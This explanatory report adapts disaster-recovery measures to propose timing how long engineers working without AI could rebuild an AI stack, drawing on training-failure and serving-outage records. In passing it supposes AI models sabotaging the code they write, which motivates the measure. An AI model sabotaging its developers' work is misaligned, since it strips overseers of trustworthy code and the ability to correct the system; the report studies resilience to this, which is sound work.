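# Measuring how long people would need to rebuild an AI system without AI help

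## What do recovery time, recovery point and repair time measure, and why apply them to people rebuilding AI?

Disaster recovery is the part of computer operations that returns failed systems to use. Organisations that depend on computers set two limits in advance. The recovery time objective (RTO) is how long a system may stay down, and the recovery point objective (RPO) is how much recent data they can accept losing. After a failure, they record how long the repair took, and the usual statistic for these repairs is the mean time to repair (MTTR).

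AI companies face a recovery problem that these measures do not ordinarily cover. At some of these companies, AI systems write most of the new code, including code used to train and run later AI systems. If that help disappeared, or if staff stopped trusting it, people would need some length of time to get a working system back on their own. Restoring an AI system, or one part of it, with people who use no AI assistance is a *human rebuild*. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a score for how long one takes, though disaster recovery already provides most of what is needed to create such a score.

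### Targets set before a failure

*Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the definitions for US federal agencies. The maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) is the total time that a system's owner will accept an interruption to a process, such as handling invoices or answering inquiries, with every kind of harm taken into account. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest that a resource, such as a server, can be unavailable before the effect on other resources, the processes they support and the MTD becomes unacceptable. In an example with made-up figures, four office processes have MTDs of 30 to 72 hours, and the servers and desktop computers they rely on have RTOs of 12 to 36 hours.

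The recovery time objective (RTO) must normally be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime (MTD). After the server is restored, staff still have to reprocess data that the outage held up before the process can resume, and that time counts toward the MTD.

The RPO is the point in time before the failure to which the organisation must be able to recover its data, so in practice it determines how often to make backups. An office that can bear to lose six hours of work needs a backup at least every six hours. Swanson and colleagues do not count the RPO as part of the MTD.

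An invented outage shows which stretch of time each measure covers. An office backs up its order database at 02:00, and the database server fails at 09:00. An engineer notices at 09:20 and by 10:00 has found the broken part and called in colleagues. They replace the part and load the backup by 12:00, then check the result until 12:30, when they let users back in. Clerks re-enter the lost orders and catch up at 16:30. At 09:00 the next day, the engineers fix the faulty power supply that had burned out the part.

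| What happened | From | To | Length | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders lost | 02:00 | 09:00 | 7 h | Compare with the RPO |
| Server unavailable | 09:00 | 12:30 | 3 h 30 min | Compare with the RTO |
| Order process disrupted | 09:00 | 16:30 | 7 h 30 min | Compare with the MTD |
| Hands-on repair | 10:00 | 12:00 | 2 h | Enters the MTTR, if R is "repair" |
| Failure to removal of the cause | 09:00 | 09:00 next day | 24 h | Enters the MTTR, if R is "resolution" |

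Suppose the office had set an MTD of eight hours, an RTO of four and an RPO of six. It would have met the MTD and RTO but missed the RPO, because it lost seven hours of orders. The RTO could be no longer than four hours because re-entry took another four, and both had to fit within the eight-hour MTD.

NIST's glossary page *RTO* credits the same guide but applies the limit to the time that components spend "in the recovery phase". In the scheme of Swanson and colleagues, formal recovery starts only once managers have activated the plan and mobilised the teams. On that reading, the clock in the example would start nearer 10:00 than 09:00, and about an hour of downtime would not be counted.

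### A statistic computed after a failure

The office had set its objectives before 09:00, and they didn't depend on whether the server failed. An organisation can compute MTTR only from a log of finished repairs, and the result may be better or worse than any target.

The R in MTTR can also stand for repair, recovery, restoration or resolution, and engineers do not all define these terms the same way. "Repair" commonly means the hands-on work, which took two hours in the example. "Recovery" and "restoration" usually run from the failure to the return of service, which took three and a half hours. "Resolution" can run until the underlying cause is gone, which took a full day. Correct figures for the same incident can therefore differ by a factor of twelve, depending on the definition.

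GitLab's *Incident Metrics* shows how much a working definition has to spell out. GitLab, which runs a platform where programmers store and review code, starts the clock when customers begin to feel the problem and stops it when staff have mitigated the problem, even if the root cause remains. If nobody recorded when the impact began, the clock starts when staff declared the incident. In the example, if someone had declared it at 09:20, starting the clock then would shorten the measured time by twenty minutes. GitLab then reports the median over a rolling 30 days, though it still calls the figure MTTR, in which the M stands for "mean". The choice can change the figure considerably, since outages of 20 minutes, 30 minutes and three and a half hours have a mean of about 87 minutes and a median of 30.

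GitLab also aims to keep its MTTR under 30 minutes. That target works much like an RTO, while the median records what happened. A score for human rebuilds similarly needs to separate the time an organisation could tolerate from the time a team took. It also needs more careful use of averages than is usual with MTTR, since critics doubt that MTTR can show a trend.

### What reconstitution means

NIST already uses *reconstitution* to mean something narrower than rebuilding. Swanson and colleagues divide the response to an outage into three phases. In the first, staff activate the plan, notify people and assess the damage. In the second, recovery, they repair or relocate the system until it can perform the functions listed in the plan. In the third, reconstitution, they check that the recovered data are complete and that all the functions work, and they may run the system at two sites at once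 until they are confident in it. Then they notify users, clear away temporary sites, take a fresh backup and write up what went wrong. In the invented outage, reconstitution begins at 12:00, when the server is already running.

For an AI system, *time to reconstitute* means the elapsed time from the start of a human rebuild until the result passes its acceptance test, a set of checks fixed beforehand. This covers all of NIST's recovery phase and the testing part of its reconstitution phase, but not the cleanup.

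The larger difference is in what the team has to know. Swanson and colleagues want recovery procedures written step by step, with no step assumed or omitted. Their sample for a network team has six steps: identify the file, look up the tape number, request the tape if it is elsewhere, log its arrival, start the recovery, and tell the team leader. Someone who has never seen the program on the tape could follow them. A team rebuilding an AI system may have no good copy and no checklist, and then it has to understand the software well enough to repair or rewrite it. Swanson and colleagues touch on this kind of knowledge when they ask that the people who assess an outage be able to carry out their procedures even without access to the written plan.

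### The parts of an AI stack

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts its training data well. The *AI stack* is the software and processes that produce and run the model.

The data pipeline collects, filters and orders the text, code and images that the model learns from. Cluster software spreads the work over many chips, often thousands, and restarts it when some fail. The training code defines the model's structure and runs the long initial training. Post-training turns the raw model into a usable assistant using example answers, ratings and practice on tasks. The serving software loads the finished weights onto chips and returns answers to users.

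An organisation can lose one of these and keep the others. If it loses all its working training code but keeps the weights and the serving software, it can still run its model, and its customers might notice nothing for months. An ordinary outage log would not record the loss, because its entries start from harm to customers.

### Why ask about people working without AI

The worry arises because AI now writes so much of this software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's own model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company previewed its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also quoted 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure counts only lines merged to production that the company can trace to Claude.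 It probably understates the share, because the tracing has gaps and other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports these figures and notes that engineers approve the code. The evidence on OpenAI is thinner because Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported what individual engineers said about their own work in January, not the share of AI-written code across the company.

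Who decided how the code should work matters more than who typed it. In September 2026 Anthropic published newer evidence on this, an index of how far Claude carries out the company's research and development. Its main finding, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, is that Claude leads about a quarter of the work. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes the method in more detail. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how each kind of task gets done, and a separate instance of Claude graded each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, devised by the research group Epoch AI. No task reached full autonomy in August.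 Over 90% of the work was rated "AI collaborates" or higher.

A Claude model did the grading, so the exact figure of 26% is somewhat uncertain. The comparable share in February was under 1%, and if both figures came from the same method, lenient grading would not easily explain the rise.

None of this proves that staff can no longer restore the systems they run. Engineers still direct and review Claude's work. Many at Anthropic think Claude's code is now about as good as their colleagues', partly in the sense that another engineer can understand it and build on it. People wrote nearly all of the company's code by hand as recently as 2024, so any loss of skill must be recent.

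But the code they would have to understand has grown very fast. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns, fairly, that this overstates the gain in productivity, but the volume alone would make a rebuild harder because somebody has to read the code. Human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. One employee described days when everything breaks for reasons they cannot see: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This is one person's remark about a bad day, not a failed rebuild, but it describes the lack of understanding that a rebuild-time score would need to detect.

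An incident from the same Anthropic essay shows why existing repair statistics would not measure how long people would need without AI. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text for context. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says the work would normally have taken two to three days. That figure is an estimate of human repair time, and the essay describes no team that tried the same repair without Claude. An incident log would record the two hours, and the company's MTTR would improve. If AI does more of the repairs each year, MTTR can keep falling while the time people would need alone gets longer.

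The reason to time a human rebuild is that people might have to work alone if no capable model were available, or if staff suspected the models of sabotaging the work. These situations are rarer than the loss of a single model, after which a company could use an older copy or a competitor's product.

### What existing proposals measure

Anthropic released its index as part of a wider proposal, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The proposal's three headings are how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power, with none for rebuild time.

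Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) go further and propose fourteen metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Five come from experiments, two from staff surveys, three from monitoring daily operations and four from company records. The metrics are meant to track, among other things, an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Chan and colleagues treat understanding as part of the capacity for oversight, and warn that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge of systems and codebases that they need to spot errors. That loss would also slow a rebuild, but none of the metrics measures rebuild time.

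Some measures come close to this. Chan and colleagues propose counting AI researchers by team and seniority, which would show roughly how many people a company could call on for a rebuild, but not whether they still know the system. They also propose using time-tracking software to see how researchers divide their hours between tasks such as writing code and prompting an AI to write it. A steady fall in the time spent writing code by hand would be a reason to suspect that skills are fading, but it would not measure those skills. Neither would a comprehension audit, which checks whether staff can explain the code they are responsible for.

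Another of the metrics does measure time. Companies would record what proportion of AI-generated work has defects and how long each defect goes undiscovered. The measured time ends when the defect is discovered, so it doesn't include the repair.

The most similar measurement is a controlled trial that gives the same research tasks to people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. The people working alone are the relevant group for a human rebuild. Chan and colleagues rate such trials as moderately feasible because skilled participants are expensive. They also expect results to be hard to compare over time, since participants differ in skill and human performance is harder to reproduce than a model's. Their trials would use benchmark tasks, which a designer specifies in advance and which rarely resemble a company's own half-documented software, so a team could do well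 on all of them and still be unable to restart its employer's training run.

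## What recovery figures do AI developers already keep, and what do they leave out?

AI developers publish detailed recovery figures for training runs but far fewer for the software that serves models to users. Training runs are better documented because they fail so often. A large model trains on thousands of chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), that work in step, so one faulty chip can halt all the others.

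### How checkpoints limit lost work

While a model trains, the software periodically saves a checkpoint, which holds the weights, the running totals used to adjust them, and the current position in the training data. After a failure, the run restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats any work done since. The interval between checkpoints therefore works as a recovery point objective (RPO), because it limits how much recent work a failure can destroy.

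Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate how much training is lost when a run fails. Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, analysed the records of a South Korean cluster from August to December 2025. The cluster was training a model with 102 billion weights on 480 GPUs across 60 machines. For most of that time, the median gap between checkpoints was 133.5 minutes.

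- A failure just before the next checkpoint would waste 2.225 × 480 = 1,068 GPU-hours.
- A failure at a random moment would waste half of that on average, or 534 GPU-hours.
- Across 23 runs that ended abnormally, the measured loss averaged 0.98 hours, or about 470 GPU-hours each and roughly 10,800 in total.

The measured average is a little below half the interval, probably because operators deliberately stopped some runs soon after a checkpoint.

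Saving checkpoints more often would lose less work, but each save takes time. The standard Young/Daly model estimates the total share of time lost as about δ/T + T/(2M), where δ is the time a save takes, T is the time between checkpoints, and M is the average time between failures. The loss is smallest when T = √(2δM). Lablup estimated δ at 18 seconds and M at 56.2 hours, so the best interval was about 45 minutes, a third of the one in use. The shorter interval would have cut the loss from 2.2% of training time to about 1.3%.

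Newer systems save much more often. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the company's first open-weight model, the software saved a full checkpoint of 7.7 terabytes every 250 steps during initial training. In the later reinforcement learning run, where the model practised tasks, checkpoints were almost twice as large and the software saved one every two steps. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes saving at every step with less than 0.9% overhead. With an RPO of a step or two, nearly all the time lost to a failure is spent restarting.

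A checkpoint protects only the state of the run, and it is useless without training code that can read it. A developer could therefore have an RPO of two steps for its weights but no tested limit for the surrounding software.

### How often training stops, and how quickly it resumes

Restarting a failed training job used to be manual work. Meta's training of its OPT model on 992 GPUs stopped more than 40 times in two weeks, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that developers usually restarted failed jobs by hand because the software of the time could not do it. During the later training described in the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), someone still had to submit a new job after every error.

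Meta had automated most of this by the time it trained Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counts 466 interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of about 16,000 GPUs. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Of the interruptions, 47 were planned, and Meta attributed about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. GPU problems alone made up 58.7% of the 419. An earlier study that Lablup cites found that failures also became more frequent with size on two Meta research clusters, which had about 24,000 older GPUs between them.

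| Training run | GPUs | Length | Stops | Average gap | Time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | up to 16,384 | 54 days | 466 | 2.8 h | over 90% |
| ByteDance, 70-billion-weight model | 9,600 | 3 months | 175 | about 12 h | up to 97% |
| Reflection AI, Beam | 6,144 | 21.9 days | 103 | 5.1 h | 77% |
| South Korean cluster | 480 | 54 days of running time | 23 | 56 h | not given |

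The last column is a poor basis for ranking the companies. Reflection AI counts only steps that survived into the final model, and its 77% covers a period that includes 1.7 days when it used the cluster for something else. Without those days, the figure is about 83%. The company also made fixes late in the run, including better fault detection and a different checkpoint interval, and the figure reached 92.3% in the final fifth of the steps.

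Larger clusters will stop more often. *MCCL* (2026) repeats an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each with a network link that fails once every five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so with 100,000 links the first failure would come after about 26 minutes.

Reflection AI reports a median of 9.7 minutes from failure to the first new training step. The first 5.5 minutes were spent noticing the failure, clearing away the old job and finding machines for the new one, and the remaining 4.2 minutes starting the training program. That is fast. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a measurement showing that setting up the network connections alone could take 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) on 2,048 GPUs.

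The 9.7 minutes don't include the time the cluster needs to regain speed after a restart. It took a median of 50 minutes to get back to 95% of its normal efficiency, so Reflection AI puts the total time for a typical restart at about an hour. In 19 cases the run crashed again before the cluster had regained full speed.

### A serving failure that lasted weeks

When training stops, the people running it usually know within minutes, but a fault in serving software can last for weeks while the model gives only slightly worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives dates for three such bugs in August and September 2025.

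| Bug | Began | First fix | Time to first fix | Left to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 Aug | 4 Sept | 30 days | Roll out the fix on two platforms by 16 Sept and on a third after that |
| Stray foreign characters and broken code in answers | 25 Aug | 2 Sept | 8 days | None reported |
| A compiler fault led to wrong choices of the next word | 25 or 26 Aug | 4 Sept | 9 or 10 days | Undo the change for another model on 12 Sept, then repair the compiler |

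Detection took most of the first bug's 30 days. Users were complaining in early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month, after a routine change began sending more traffic to the wrong servers. At the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of requests to one model, up from 0.8% at the start. Once the investigation opened, diagnosis and a first fix took perhaps a week, and the rollout took another twelve days. The second and third bugs appeared at about the time the investigation opened, and Anthropic doesn't give separate dates for their detection and diagnosis. Anthropic's public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the whole incident resolved on 17 September, 43 days after the first bug began.

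The company's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three bugs together produced seemingly contradictory reports.

The compiler fault is the most instructive of the three for a human rebuild. In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. In August they rewrote the code, believed they had removed the cause, and took the workaround out. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which then affected users. The symptoms changed with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. A team writing this software from scratch would also lack the workaround and could easily hit the same bug, and well-organized instructions might not warn them about it.

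Engineers dealt with the second and third bugs by reverting to an earlier version of the software. Anthropic does not say whether they used Claude to look for the bugs, so these durations are not evidence of how long repair takes people without AI help.

### What the figures leave out

Almost all of these recoveries restarted software that was still intact. In the reinforcement learning run at Reflection AI, automation resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures, and people had to restore service in two. Seven other automatic attempts were cut short, and the record is unclear for one failure. Across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, Wan and colleagues found that immediately replacing a machine flagged by a check resolved 32.5% of failures, trying again resolved 22.7%, and returning to older code resolved 9.2%. All these remedies need a working copy of the code to restart, and the last also needs an older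 copy.

The automation is also software that people would have to rebuild. The main parts of ByteDance's recovery system total roughly 40,000 lines of code, based on the sizes Wan and colleagues give, and they also depend on an internal scheduler and an internal database. If people rebuilt the training code without any such automation, they would have to restart a run of Llama 3's size by hand every three hours, day and night.

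Developers can also recover quickly without finding the exact cause of a fault, and Wan and colleagues chose to do so. When a job hangs, their system compares what the programs on each machine are doing, finds those that differ from the majority, and removes the whole group of machines they belong to, typically eight, of which one or two are faulty. In one case it removed six machines and training resumed, but it took several days of background testing to find that two of them had defective processor cores. This is sensible when thousands of expensive chips are idle. But the restart time is then a poor guide to how long people take to understand a fault, and a rebuild team cannot swap out a program it doesn't understand.

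A few cases come closer to what a rebuild would involve. Wan and colleagues describe a communication fault that took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand, and a chip silently producing wrong results that took over eight hours of stress testing to find. Their system took an average of 71 minutes to resolve invalid numbers in training, compared with ten seconds for a missing GPU. A single average over both kinds of fault would mostly reflect how often GPUs go missing.

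Even a manual recovery time may have little to do with skill. Lablup reported a median downtime of 3.3 hours for 17 manual recoveries and 1.9 hours for four automatic ones, though the comparison is weak with so few automatic cases. The manual times ranged up to 53 hours because some failures happened at night or at weekends, when nobody was there to respond. Automatic restarts also kept failing for hours after one hardware replacement because nobody had renewed the GPU licences.

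Getting a new system to work for the first time resembles a rebuild more than any restart does. Lablup describes a storage bottleneck that appeared with 60 machines but not in tests with two to four. Staff from five organisations, including the chip and storage suppliers, diagnosed it together. Loading the training data on the same cluster once took over eight hours because programs were blocking each other's access to files. Developers seldom publish how long this sort of work takes from start to finish, though those figures would be better evidence of rebuild time than more data on automatic restarts.

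*Rebuilding AI after a cyber event will be a massive operational challenge* (2026), a short note from the advisory firm MHA, reports that insurance claims after cyberattacks have included AI systems that their owners could not restore to the earlier standard. The firm gives no cases or durations, so the note is more a reason to look for such evidence than evidence itself.

### When an AI agent makes the repair

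Most of the automation described so far is ordinary software that follows fixed rules and would keep running without language models. AI agents that investigate faults differ because they take over the diagnosis itself. Wan and colleagues describe an earlier system by Hu and colleagues that uses a language model and hand-written rules to work out from a stopped job's logs what went wrong. Wan and colleagues criticise the system for relying on logs alone, since a job that hangs may not log anything.

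There is little published evidence on how well such agents perform inside AI companies. The clearest example is still Claude tracing the cause of a wave of crashed training jobs at Anthropic. Companies have good reason to publish successes like this, and one success doesn't show how often the agents fail.

Both kinds of automation leave people with less practice. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), about training the Apertus models on a Swiss supercomputer, describes how lessons from running the system are increasingly built into reusable services, so people have less need to interpret faults and intervene. This can preserve knowledge as well as replace it. At Reflection AI, the person on call entered every failure and its remedy in a shared logbook that later shifts could search, the kind of record a rebuild team would want.

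### AI use and recovery time in software surveys

Outside the AI companies, the main evidence comes from surveys of software teams. DORA (2025), a research programme at Google Cloud, long tracked four measures of software delivery, including the time to restore service after a failure. In 2025 it moved to five measures and renamed its annual report *State of AI-assisted Software Development*.

The 2025 survey found that teams using more AI delivered software somewhat better. Nathen Harvey, who leads the programme, told TechTarget, "It's not a huge improvement, but it is decidedly an improvement." The survey reports the effect in standard deviations from the average respondent, so nobody can convert it into hours of downtime saved.

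It is also hard to tell how much of the gain, if any, reflects faster recovery. According to the industry analyst firm RedMonk (2025), the programme used to count restore time as a sign of stability, together with the share of changes that fail. In 2024 it moved restore time to the throughput group, alongside how often teams release software and how quickly a change reaches users. A higher throughput score could therefore come entirely from faster releases. The respondents were also describing teams with their usual tools, which for many included AI.

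Meanwhile, incidents may be growing more common, according to data from Faros AI, which sells tools for tracking engineering teams. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* includes the company's own 2026 measurements, separate from the survey's data, in which incidents per pull request (a batch of code changes submitted for review) rose by 242.7%. If the rise is real, it could even shorten the average repair time, because many small incidents with quick fixes would lower the mean.

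### How MTTR can fall while people get slower

An invented example shows how the two quantities can differ. A company has 100 faults in its first year. Scripts restart 60 of the failed jobs in ten minutes each, and engineers without AI fix the other 40 in four hours each. Two years later the company has the same 100 faults, but an AI agent now fixes 35 of them in half an hour each and leaves five to the engineers. By then, engineers working without AI would need six hours per fault, because the code has grown and they have had less practice.

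| | Year 1 | Year 3, as logged | Year 3, without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 60 × 10 min | 60 × 10 min | 60 × 10 min |
| AI agent | none | 35 × 30 min | none |
| Engineers | 40 × 4 h | 5 × 4 h, with AI help | 40 × 6 h |
| Mean time to repair | 102 min | 28.5 min | 150 min |

The logged MTTR falls by almost three quarters, while the time the company would need without its agent rises by almost half. The log is accurate, but it omits the six-hour figure because nobody repairs anything without AI in year three.

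The six hours are an assumption, and three would be just as plausible. Clearer documentation, better monitoring or simpler code might make people faster on their own even as they do fewer repairs, and the logged MTTR would still be 28.5 minutes. To find out which is happening, the company would have to time its engineers fixing some of the faults without the agent.

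## How should the clock, the starting point and the finish line of a human rebuild be defined?

A company that times its engineers without AI needs to set the timing rules before they begin. Meta's accounts of its recent rebuild show how unclear the timing can otherwise be. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new AI lab. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes rebuilding the software for initial training "over the last nine months". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Nine months ago we rebuilt our AI stack from scratch", according to The Next Web (2026). Read literally, Meta's wording means the work took nine months, while Wang's means it was done nine months earlier. Neither gives the date when the new stack first worked.

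Meta was also trying to improve its stack rather than recreate the old one. It reports matching its earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta doesn't say in the announcement whether its engineers used AI tools, though by 2026 they very probably did. So the nine months suggest only that replacing a large company's stack can take most of a year.

No standard defines a clock for human rebuilds. The rules below are a new construction that borrows parts from maintenance and disaster recovery standards.

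### The basic formula

Let t₀ be the moment the clock starts. Let A(t) equal 1 if the rebuilt system passes its acceptance test at time t, and 0 if it does not. The time to reconstitute is then

T = min{t : A(t) = 1} − t₀

The first term is the time the system first passes. If a team starts at 09:00 on 1 March and its system first passes at 09:00 on 25 May, T is 85 days.

Ending the rebuild at the first passing score is a problem because AI test scores vary by chance. A team that can retake the test without limit will eventually pass with a system that isn't good enough. If that system has a one-in-five chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing at least once in five attempts. The tester can limit the number of attempts or require two consecutive passes. The same system would pass both attempts in any given pair only 4% of the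 time.

The clock stops when the last check succeeds. In NIST's contingency guide, staff end the reconstitution phase by declaring in a log that the system is operating normally. That declaration may have to wait for a meeting, so using it as the finish line could add time unrelated to the rebuild.

### When the clock starts

Restoring a system takes longer than repairing it. In the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, *Mean Time to Restoration* is the sum of four periods: detecting the failure, waiting for the repair to start, repairing, and waiting until the component is available again. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, also prefers this wider meaning. The entry for *mean time to restoration* (2015) in Electropedia, its online vocabulary, marks "mean time to repair" and "mean time to recovery" as deprecated.

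In a planned test, nobody has to detect a failure and the team is already assembled, so the result leaves out two of the four stretches. These can last for weeks, as detection did for one of Anthropic's serving bugs. A company that uses a test to predict a real outage has to add time for both.

After a real loss, staff can write down when it happened, when someone noticed, when a manager authorised the rebuild, and when the team began. Using the team's start as t₀ in both tests and real losses keeps their results comparable. *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016) recommends deciding in advance what conditions trigger a recovery plan, who may invoke it and how staff will hear about it. Without those decisions, two companies could respond to the same loss at the same speed and record different start times.

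The clock starts when the team first receives any of the surviving material, and the team's AI tools must be turned off at that moment. If the tester hands out the documents two weeks early so that everyone can prepare, those two weeks count toward the rebuild time, because reading is a large part of rebuilding. If the AI tools stayed on for one more evening, someone could ask a model to explain the whole codebase and save the answer.

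### Waiting, working and person-hours

The clock should keep running while the team waits for hardware or a training run, since the organisation is still without its system. But a long wait can hide how quickly people worked, so the tester also has to record the waits.

Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, already distinguishes most of the quantities involved. *Maintenance time* is the whole duration of a maintenance job, including delays. *Active maintenance time* (2024) excludes *logistic delay* (2024), which is time spent waiting for the resources needed to start or continue the job. Waiting for replacement chips to arrive would count as logistic delay. *Maintenance man-hours* (2015) adds up the time each person spends on the job. According to a note in the entry, this total measures the use of resources, not how long the job took.

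A training run doesn't fit this scheme well. The chips have already arrived, so waiting for the run to finish isn't a logistic delay. Active maintenance time would probably include the wait, even if nobody was working during it.

Training runs can take up most of a rebuild. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, says that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the 32-billion-weight version, using a cluster of 1,024 GPUs and working software. Initial training and its follow-up stages took about 47 days. Post-training took about nine, partly because staff ran each stage several times with different settings. One stretch of initial training took 35 days on the full cluster and would have taken roughly 70 on half of it, however skilled the staff were.

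A rebuild result therefore needs three separate figures:

- Elapsed time is T itself, including nights, weekends and every wait.
- Working time is the part of T during which at least one person is working on the rebuild.
- Person-hours are the hours that each member of the team worked, added together.

If six people rebuild a data pipeline in 40 eight-hour days and another thirty rebuild the same one in 20, the larger team halves the elapsed time but uses 4,800 person-hours instead of 1,920. A company in an emergency would care most about the 20 days, while one wondering whether it still employs enough people who can do the work would care more about the 1,920 hours.

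Nobody can calculate one figure reliably from another. Dividing the larger team's 4,800 hours among six people gives 100 days, but a group of six would spend less time coordinating and might finish much sooner. The actual small team took 40 days.

### What the team starts with

An ordinary recovery point objective (RPO) concerns data, and a single backup time is often enough to show whether an organisation met it. An AI stack needs a separate date for each surviving component. A company might have yesterday's code, weights from last week's checkpoint, training data from two months ago and documents last updated fourteen months ago. The gaps between these dates also matter, because new code may not load old weights, and old documents may describe software that engineers have since replaced.

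The list has to include small things that could stop the work. NIST's guide advises organisations to keep copies of system software, drivers, installation media and licence keys at another location. It also advises them to store encryption keys apart from the encrypted backups but keep them accessible. If nobody can decrypt a backup, the tester should record it as lost.

The list should also include hardware. Disaster planners classify backup sites by how ready they are. In NIST's terms, a cold site has power and network connections but no computers, a warm site has some of the equipment, and a hot site has the hardware, software and support staff in place. A team that starts at a cold site may spend weeks on purchasing and installation before it can run any code. For a test of people's ability to rebuild software, it makes sense to provide a working cluster of a fixed size.

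An item can also survive without being trustworthy. If staff suspect that a model has sabotaged the code, the starting point is the last copy they trust, which may be much older than the last copy they have. If Anthropic trusted only code from before February 2025, when Claude wrote very little of it, a rebuild beginning in December 2026 would start from code that was nearly two years old. Staff could instead check the newer code, but the time spent checking would count toward the rebuild.

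Undocumented knowledge is harder to record, since nobody can list everything that people failed to write down. Anthropic's engineers could not have listed the bug that their workaround was hiding, because they did not know about it. A tester can, however, record which team members have worked on each component, how recently, and whether they did so by hand. If the team includes such a person for only two of the five components, the tester writes "two of five". The tester can imitate the loss of key staff by leaving the current maintainers off the team.

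*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes Edward Raff's attempts, over several years, to reproduce algorithms from machine learning papers with independently written code. Raff excluded a paper from the results if he saw its original code before succeeding. A rebuild team that has seen the lost code has a similar advantage. Excluding everyone who has seen it would be unrealistic for a company that still employs them, but the record has to show who they are.

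### Why times from different starting states cannot be compared

Three starting states illustrate how much the task can change.

**Everything survives except the AI tools.** Nothing is broken in this case, so the system passes its test immediately and the formula gives T = 0. To measure anything, the tester has to set a task, such as repairing a fault planted in the cluster software or taking a new training run from launch to acceptance. The result then shows whether people can operate and repair the stack, but not whether they could write it again.

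The tester also has to decide what counts as an AI tool. Coding assistants and chatbots clearly do, and so do search engines that place AI-written answers above their results. Software that restarts failed jobs by fixed rules does not. Models that form part of the stack, such as those that filter training text or grade answers during post-training, are harder to classify. A reasonable rule is to let these models do their usual job, list them in the record, and forbid the team from asking them for help.

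**The code survives but the weights are gone.** The team has to train the model again. If the code works, people will have little to do for most of the training except watch the run and deal with failures. The elapsed time depends mainly on the size of the model and the number of chips.

**Only documents survive.** The team has design notes, papers and records of past runs, but no code or weights, so it has to write the software before it can train anything. The closest thing to evidence on this case is Raff's attempts to reproduce 255 papers. Raff succeeded with 162 (63.5%), where success meant confirming at least 75% of a paper's claims. For the 90 successes with known start and end dates, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2020) reports a median time of 53.5 days and a mean of 218.8 days. The mean is higher because some papers took months or years.

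These are calendar days, and Raff worked on and off, so they don't measure working time or person-hours. They come from one person, leave out the 93 failures, and concern single algorithms, which are far smaller than an AI stack. Still, they show how widely times can vary even when every attempt starts from the same kind of document.

Document quality seems to explain part of that variation. In Raff's statistical model, papers with excellent readability reached completion at about 4.5 times the baseline rate, and those with low readability at about a quarter of it. Raff interprets these as changes in the time needed by the same factors, which would be exact only if the chance of finishing stayed constant from day to day. The same person did the work and rated the readability, so a frustrating attempt could have lowered the rating. Even so, a record that notes only that documents were kept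 omits important information about their quality.

A hypothetical team of ten, each working eight hours a day, illustrates the three figures. The planted fault takes four people three days. Retraining takes the whole team four days of preparation, followed by a 56-day run like Olmo 3's, which one person checks for an hour a day. Starting from documents adds 140 days of writing and testing code before the same preparation and run.

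| What survives | Elapsed time | Working time | Person-hours | Elapsed time if people worked twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything but the AI tools | 3 days | 24 h | 96 | 1.5 days |
| Code, but no weights | 60 days | 88 h | 376 | 58 days |
| Documents only | 200 days | 1,208 h | 11,576 | 128 days |

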